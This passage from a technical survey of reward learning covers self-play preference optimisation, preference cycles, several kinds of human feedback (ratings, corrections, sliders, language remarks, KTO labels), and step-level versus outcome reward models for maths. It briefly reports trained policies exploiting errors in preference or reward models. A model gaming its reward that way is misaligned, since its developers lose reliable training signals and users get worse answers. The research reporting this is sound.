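The bottom row shows the clearest result. Against a fixed opponent, each response has a fixed win rate, which is a score. The policy trained on this score beat that opponent but did badly against nearly every other opponent, and Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors in the preference model.

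The comparison with the reward-trained policy is less conclusive. The 59.8% comes from the best of several settings, and the neighbouring settings did worse with no clear pattern. The two approaches also used different learned judges and penalty weights. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is better. It also doesn't show that the summaries produced any cycles, so the gain may come from the slightly more accurate preference model or from the changing opponent.

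### One policy playing itself

Training two policies against each other tends to be unstable and takes more memory. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single policy can play against itself instead, because both sides of the game are identical. In the paper's method, SPO, the policy produces several trajectories, a preference model or other judge compares them, and each trajectory's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The same trajectory may earn a lower reward later in training, because the policy has improved and the trajectories it is compared with are better. The proof applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the final one.

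The experiments with SPO used simulated control tasks and artificial preferences. When the preferences came from a single reward, SPO needed fewer samples than repeatedly fitting a reward model. When some preferences were flipped at random, the two methods did about equally well. SPO could also learn from a rule that applied a different criterion to the last quarter of a trajectory, which a sum of step rewards can't express. With cyclic preferences built by pooling several groups, SPO found the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-based method always settled on a single option.

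A similarly named method for language models, SPPO, works in rounds. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a judge estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses. Training then raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to how far its win rate is from 50%. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes SPPO as the case of Nash learning in which the reference policy is the current policy. Each response has its own target, so SPPO's loss, unlike DPO's, penalises a winning response for becoming less likely.

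*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that SPPO did better than DPO and IPO on several benchmarks, though all training used a single dataset, UltraFeedback. *S-SPPO* (2026) presents a variant that also accounts for how similar two responses are in meaning, because SPPO's estimated win rates can be poorly calibrated. The online version of IPO, which Tang and colleagues used to compare fresh with stored responses, is also a form of self-play, and Munos and colleagues note that it approximates the same equilibrium.

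### How often preferences form cycles

The case for these methods depends partly on how common preference cycles are. Swamy and colleagues cite Tversky (1969) as evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences, and May (1954) to argue that pooled preferences are likely to contain cycles too.

Pooling people's preferences can create a cycle even if each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If three people ranked three summaries at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle with probability 1/18.

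A cycle is more likely when there are more responses. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so random rankings by three people would produce about seven cycles on average. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under assumptions it calls mild, that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. It also proves that a reward model can represent the preferences only if there is no cycle. But the only cycle could be among poor responses that the policy never gives, in which case it would not affect the policy.

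Cycles can go undetected in ordinary training data, because detecting one requires comparisons of all three pairs and many datasets contain only one pair per prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the answers they were shown, so no single person's ranking could contain a cycle.

Cycles that do appear may be mistakes. If three responses are equally good and a judge picks the winner of each pair by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from evaluators' judgements improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concluded that most of the cycles were noise. This is the best evidence against giving cycles much weight, though some of the removed cycles could still have reflected real disagreements, even if results improved on average.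 Language models can also be inconsistent judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests Llama 3 models for inconsistency while varying the order of the options.

Tests of more flexible preference models mostly use cycles that researchers have built. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took ratings from UltraFeedback and switched criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty and B beat C on helpfulness, while C still beat A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built similar cycles, then added a fourth response that beat the other three. Its model learns the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately, and was more accurate than the earlier paper's general preference model, whose two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle. These results show which models can represent a cycle, but not how often people's preferences contain one.

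### Why a score may be enough

A reward model needs much less computation when there are many responses to compare. Ranking 25 summaries takes 25 scores, but comparing every pair takes 300 predictions, or 600 if the program presents each pair in both orders. Nash-MD avoids most of these predictions by comparing only two responses at a time, but SPO and SPPO need several comparisons for every response. Predicting the winner directly also gave only a small gain in accuracy on Reddit summaries.

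Another argument for preference models is that they protect minorities. If people are evenly split between two answers and the KL penalty is weak, a tiny error in the reward model can make the policy give the same answer almost every time. With a stronger penalty, such as $\beta = 0.1$, if the two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.01, the best policy gives one about 52% of the time and the other about 48%. In the cycle example, where the scores differ more, the best policy would give A 98% of the time with the same penalty.

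Win rates also ignore how strongly people prefer one option. In the earlier chatbot example, jokes lost most comparisons with plain answers but had the higher average reward. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy would never joke. Munos and colleagues give a similar example in which the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, yet the policy with the highest average score loses just over half its comparisons with another policy. They regard this as a fault of maximising scores. Someone who cares about the size of the benefit could reasonably see it as a fault of maximising win rates.

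A preference model is most useful when people disagree in a stable way and the policy can acceptably vary its answers. Even then, the equilibrium only protects against losing to a rival policy. In the cycle example, one user in six would get B, although 90% of people prefer A to B.

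## Ratings, demonstrations, corrections and step labels

Nearly all the methods so far learn from comparisons, but a person can also rate a clip out of ten, demonstrate the task or push a robot onto a better path. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six kinds of feedback on the same ten tasks, and other kinds often did as well as comparisons or better. A program generated all the feedback, though, so the experiment measures what a reward model can learn from each kind, not how well people can give it.

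### Every reply as a choice

To learn from a push, a program needs to know how likely a person with a given reward would be to push that way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formula that covers pushes, comparisons and many other replies. The designer has to supply two things. The choice set $C$ contains every reply the person could have given, including those she never saw listed. The grounding function $\psi$ turns each reply into a trajectory, because only trajectories have rewards. The probability of reply $c$ is then

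$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. If a reply fits many trajectories, their average reward goes into the formula.

For a comparison, the choice set is the two clips, and the grounding function maps each clip to itself. If $\beta = 1$ and the clips have the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the person picks the left clip with probability $e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2} + e^{0.4}) = 0.69$, which is the Bradley–Terry prediction.

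Grounding a correction takes more work. Suppose the tea arm carries the cup across the table at a constant height, and halfway across the person pushes it up by 4 cm. The grounding function returns the smoothest path that goes through the new point and keeps the old start and end. If the path has five points, their heights rise by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 cm. Suppose also that she could have pushed the arm down by the same amount or left it alone, and that the program is considering whether she wants the cup higher or lower. If she wants it higher, the raised path is worth 1, the original 0 and the lowered path −1. If she wants it lower, the signs are reversed.

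| Reply | Probability if she wants it higher | Probability if she wants it lower |
|---|---|---|
| Push up | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Leave it alone | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Push down | 0.09 | 0.67 |

If both hypotheses start out equally likely, a push upwards raises the probability of "higher" to 0.88. A program that treated the push as a plain comparison between the raised path and the original would reach only 0.73, because it would ignore that she could have pushed down. But if the arm was already as low as it could go, she could not have pushed it down, and 0.88 is too high. Jeon and colleagues warn that it is easy to get the choice set wrong when nobody has written it down.

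Other kinds of feedback can also be treated as choices from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Switching the robot off is a choice between letting it continue on its path and having it stand still from that moment on. With spoken instructions, considering what else the person could have said helps the program avoid silly readings. A robot arm could obey "keep away from the laptop" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would probably have said "stay still".

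Ratings out of ten don't suit the formula as well. Metz and colleagues write them in the same notation, but map every rating to the clip being rated. All ten possible ratings then have the same reward, so the formula makes them equally likely and the rating carries no information. In practice, they fit ratings with a squared error instead. For simple praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people judge a robot against their expectations. Praise then means that the robot behaved better than the person expected, and punishment means that it behaved worse.

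To combine several replies, the program multiplies their probabilities, using a separate $\beta$ for each kind of reply. If the person who pushed the arm up later also picks the raised path over the original in a comparison, the probability of "higher" rises from 0.88 to 0.95. This assumes the replies are independent once the reward is known, which may not hold if she makes the same mistake twice. The program can also calculate which kind of feedback it expects to be most informative and request it. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were better later, which supports the order DemPref uses.

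### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

Six of Metz and colleagues' ten tasks involved simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm that sweeps an object into a goal, and three involved driving. For each task, they trained expert agents on the true reward and saved copies at various stages of training. They then cut 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from the copies' behaviour, so the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled.

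| Feedback | How the program generated it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | It divided the range of true returns into ten equal bands and gave each clip a mark from 1 to 10 | To match the mark (squared error) |
| Comparison | It preferred the clip with the higher return and left out near-ties | To predict the winner (Bradley–Terry) |
| Demonstration | It ran the experts from a saved state and kept the best run | To prefer the demonstration to random behaviour |
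| Correction | It ran the experts from the clip's starting state and kept the best run if it beat the clip | To prefer the correction to the original clip |
| Description | It sorted similar states and actions into 10,000 groups and averaged the true reward in each | To match the group's average (squared error) |
| Descriptive preference | It preferred the group with the higher average | To predict the winner (Bradley–Terry) |

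The team fitted each reward model once and then trained an agent on it, repeating the process with five separately generated sets of feedback.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. On three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts, but on Swimmer and Ant the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

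The success of descriptions isn't very surprising, since they give the reward model something close to the true reward of single steps, so it doesn't have to work out which of 50 steps made a clip good. But a person would have to give a numerical score to thousands of groups of joint angles and motor commands, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect. Equal numbers of labels also don't mean equal effort, since a demonstration takes far longer than a comparison.

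Comparisons still worked fairly well with fewer labels, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This favours comparisons when people's time is short. However, the team sampled the smaller sets from the full ones without recalculating the rating bands or the groups, so the test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions.

Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. A rating could shift up or down the scale. A comparison flipped only if the error changed which clip had the higher return, so most flips were in close pairs. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded states and actions. Descriptions were the most robust, with noise having a strong effect only on Swimmer, where it improved the agent. Moderate noise also sometimes helped corrections, and they suspect that it stops the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. They think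 their noise may understate human error because it leaves out misunderstandings and slips of the hand.

**Accuracy of the rewards.** Most kinds of feedback produced rewards that correlated closely with the true one. Corrections and demonstrations didn't, because they came from the experts' behaviour instead of directly from the reward. But the correlation poorly predicted how well agents did. Agents came close to the experts on Humanoid even though the rewards correlated poorly, and fell short on Ant even though they correlated well. The team measured the correlation on stored behaviour, and an agent can go wrong on behaviour that wasn't stored.

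**Combinations.** The team averaged the predictions of all six reward models, and also tried giving more weight to whichever model was most certain. On Half-Cheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On the two-legged Walker, it did no better than the six models' average performance, and sometimes did worse. In preliminary trials on Half-Cheetah with feedback on single steps, any two kinds of feedback other than corrections did better together than either did alone. A designer might therefore do better combining two or three kinds that work well than using every kind available.

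### The dimensions that change the algorithm

"Rating" and "correction" are imprecise labels, and two systems that both collect ratings may need different programs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and proposes nine dimensions to replace such labels.

| Dimension | Main values |
|---|---|
| Intent | To evaluate, instruct or describe, or no intent |
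| Expression | Explicit or implicit |
| Engagement | On request or volunteered |
| Target relation | Absolute or relative |
| Content level | An instance of behaviour, a feature, or the situation of the person giving feedback |
| Target actuality | Observed or hypothetical behaviour |
| Temporal granularity | A step, a segment, an episode or all behaviour |
| Choice set size | Two options, several or infinitely many |
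| Exclusivity | The only source of feedback or one of several |

The target relation has the most direct effect, because it determines the loss. The reward model has to match a number if the judgement is absolute and reproduce an order if it is relative. Temporal granularity determines how much credit assignment the program has to do. The size of the choice set determines the number of terms in the denominator of Jeon and colleagues' formula. For demonstrations and pushes, the choice set is so large that the program has to approximate the sum.

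Engagement affects what the program can assume about how the clips were chosen. The selection method is known when the program requests feedback, but people who volunteer feedback choose for themselves what to judge. A chatbot's users, for example, may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when an answer is very good or very bad. The absence of a click may then mean that the answer was acceptable, and a program that learns only from clicks misses this.

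Content level determines what a label applies to. "Never tilt the cup" applies to every state in which the cup might tilt, not just to one clip. "I can't see small objects very well" gives no information about the reward, but the program could use it to give some of the person's answers less weight. Target actuality determines which behaviour the reward model gets information about. Comparisons usually cover behaviour that the policy has produced, while a demonstration can show behaviour unlike anything the policy has done.

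Some forms of expression require an additional model. Unlike a button press, a frown or a spoken complaint has to go through something like a sentiment classifier first, and the classifier's errors end up in the reward. Exclusivity matters when two sources judge the same behaviour differently, for example because two members of a household want a book on different shelves. The program then needs a rule for handling the disagreement, since averaging would treat it as noise.

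### Sliders, marks and remarks from real people

Simulated feedback can't show whether people find more informative feedback harder to give. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

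**A slider between two clips.** Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people show how much they prefer one clip to the other. The slider goes from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. The program assumes that its position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a point where the person pushes it all the way:

$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta} \quad \text{if } |r(P) - r(Q)| < \alpha\,\delta$$

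Here $\psi$ is the slider's position, $P$ and $Q$ are the two trajectories, $\delta$ is the largest difference between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ describes how readily the person uses the ends of the slider. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a difference of 2 puts the slider at 0.4. From a plain choice, the program would learn only that the difference is positive. The program learns $\alpha$ along with the reward weights, because people use sliders differently.

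In 284 simulated runs, the slider did better than a choice between "left", "right" and "about equal". When questions were selected by information gain, the similarity between the learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice, where 1 is a perfect match. The slider also helped when questions were random.

Eighteen people in one study and 14 in another then taught a robot to serve a drink. They watched videos of the robot online and answered ten questions for each method. The rewards learned from the slider predicted their answers to new questions better than those learned from the plain choice ($p < 0.001$), whether the questions were random or selected. But when people watched the best trajectory under each learned reward, they didn't rate the slider's trajectories significantly higher. They also found the plain choice slightly easier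 ($p < 0.01$) and just as expressive.

The new questions in the main analysis also used the slider, which may have helped the method that had learned from slider answers. People were also less precise with the slider than the simulated users. In the main simulations, the random error in the slider's position had a standard deviation of 0.1, but after trials with pilot users the team set it to 0.35 for the studies. Wilde and colleagues think this may mean their model of how people use a slider is wrong.

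**Marks for single clips.** Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, learns from marks such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and uses only their order. It works as follows:

1. The program draws one clip from each class of marks.
2. The reward model predicts each clip's return.
3. The program ranks the clips by predicted return.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the marks.

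Suppose the marks are 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts returns of 1.0, 4.5 and 3.2. The ranks are then 0, 2 and 1, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers, so they provide no useful gradient for training. The program therefore uses smoothed ranks that change gradually with the predicted returns.

An older rating method, RbRL, needs numerical boundaries between the rating classes and pulls all clips with the same rating towards the same return. R4 needs no boundaries and lets returns vary within a class. It comes with a proof that, if the ratings contain no errors, the rewards that minimise its loss are exactly those that order the classes correctly.

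In simulation, R4 was tested against RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE and QPA. It learned significantly faster than all of them on three of six robot tasks and reached a higher final return on four. Every method had the same number of labels, but a comparison involves two clips, so the rating methods required half as much viewing. R4 also had its own schedule and its own way of selecting clips. The team removed these in three tasks, and R4 did about as well without them in two.

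Only eight people took part in the human study. Each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks, with seven people rating a robot arm and six rating Hopper. R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than RbRL in both tasks ($p < 0.006$). Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them gave comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings are easier or more useful than comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found ratings less effort.

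People could choose how many classes to use, and they used between 4 and 12. Some put only a single clip in a class, and many gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to these ratings. The team trained a separate reward model for each person, which avoided the problem that people may use the same number to mean different things.

**Remarks in ordinary language.** Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, show the person a single trajectory and let her say how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". Before the program can use such a remark, it has to learn what the words mean for the robot's movements. It trains on pairs of trajectories A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. One network turns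 each trajectory into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a language model turns the sentence into another, $\psi$. Apart from a term that controls the size of these numbers, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\psi^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big),$$

which is small when the sentence and the change in movement point in the same direction.

These sentences only describe differences. "Faster" is the right label if B is faster, even if nobody wants it to be. When a user later makes the same remark about a trajectory, the program treats it as a request. It can look for a trajectory that differs from the current one in that direction, or use the remark as evidence about the user's reward. Such a verbal correction specifies which aspect to change, which a choice between two clips does not.

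In studies with people and a real robot, users' ratings were on average 23.9% higher with language than with comparisons, and learning was 11.3% more time-efficient. Ratings rose a further 8.31% when the method chose trajectories by how informative it expected the user's remark to be, rather than at random. These gains don't account for the work of describing the training pairs, which somebody has to do before the first user can give feedback. The method also can't be expected to understand remarks about things those descriptions don't cover.

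### Answers marked good or bad

Chatbot companies can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer from their users, and these don't form pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted direct policy learning to this kind of data. Let $\rho(y)$ be the same probability ratio as in DPO. Leaving out the weights that balance the two kinds of label, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho(y) - z)\big) & \text{if the answer is good,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - \log \rho(y))\big) & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

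The baseline $z$ is a rough estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference, measured by KL divergence. A good answer must gain more probability than this baseline to count as a success. The idea comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

The curve is flat at both ends. If the policy strongly contradicts a label, so that the quantity in the large brackets is −5, the update is about 1/38 as large as at 0. DPO instead makes its largest updates on the comparisons that the policy gets most wrong. KTO is therefore less sensitive to accidental clicks, but it may also fail to learn from labels that are correct but hard to learn.

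Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its training data came from comparisons split into good and bad answers. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers. A language model judged the answers in these tests.

Marking answers separately doesn't necessarily prevent likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, DPO had the same loss whether the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers were +2 and −1 or −4 and −7. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z$ held at 0, KTO's average loss is 0.463 in the first case and 0.465 in the second. KTO's loss curve is nearly straight for small values, so when every good answer is paired with a bad one, the loss again depends almost entirely on the gap between their log-ratios.

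People also judge answers differently when they score them one at a time than when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and choices between pairs of the same answers. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. Random choices between two options would disagree only half the time, so many of these disagreements presumably involve a tie in one format and a clear preference in the other. People also tended to give higher scores to answers that contained a lot of information, but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers directly.

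The feedback format also affected the evaluation. Judges who compared answers directly favoured the model trained on choices over the one trained on scores, but this advantage disappeared when judges scored single answers. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

### Labels on every step

When a language model solves a maths problem, people can label its final answer or each line of its reasoning. Final answers are easy to label because a program can compare them with a known answer. But if only the final answer is labelled, a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full credit.

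In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels on school-level problems. Training with either kind of label led to similar error rates in the final answers. To get correct reasoning, they needed step labels or a reward model that behaved as if it had learned from them. Their best system reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a mistake in the reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Reward models trained only on final answers agreed fairly well with human step labels, perhaps because checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer will be right.

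Step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, but only 0.25 if one of those steps drops to 0.3. They used the reward model to pick one of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

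The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, and their large reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels again produced the better reward model. However, the researchers only tested how well the models selected among finished solutions, and didn't train a policy on the scores.

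Few developers can pay for labels on that scale, and many later projects generated them automatically. In a common method, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that this method produced worse reward models than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. A strong model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step, so the score partly reflects the ability of the model continuing the solution. The team got better results by keeping only the examples on which this method and a language-model judge agreed.

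Developers of reasoning models have mostly gone back to rewarding final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It reports that steps are hard to define outside maths-like problems and that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. It also warns that a policy trained against a learned step model will exploit the model's errors. It still considers such models good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

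Some theory also supports learning from final answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by a factor at most polynomial in the length of the solution. That factor can still be large in practice, so step labels may save a lot of data even where the theorem holds.

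Other researchers try to derive step rewards from outcome labels. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict whether a whole solution is correct, using the same kind of log-ratio as DPO's implicit reward. This gives each token its own reward without any step labels. They keep updating the model on the policy's latest solutions during training, which requires only checking the final answers.
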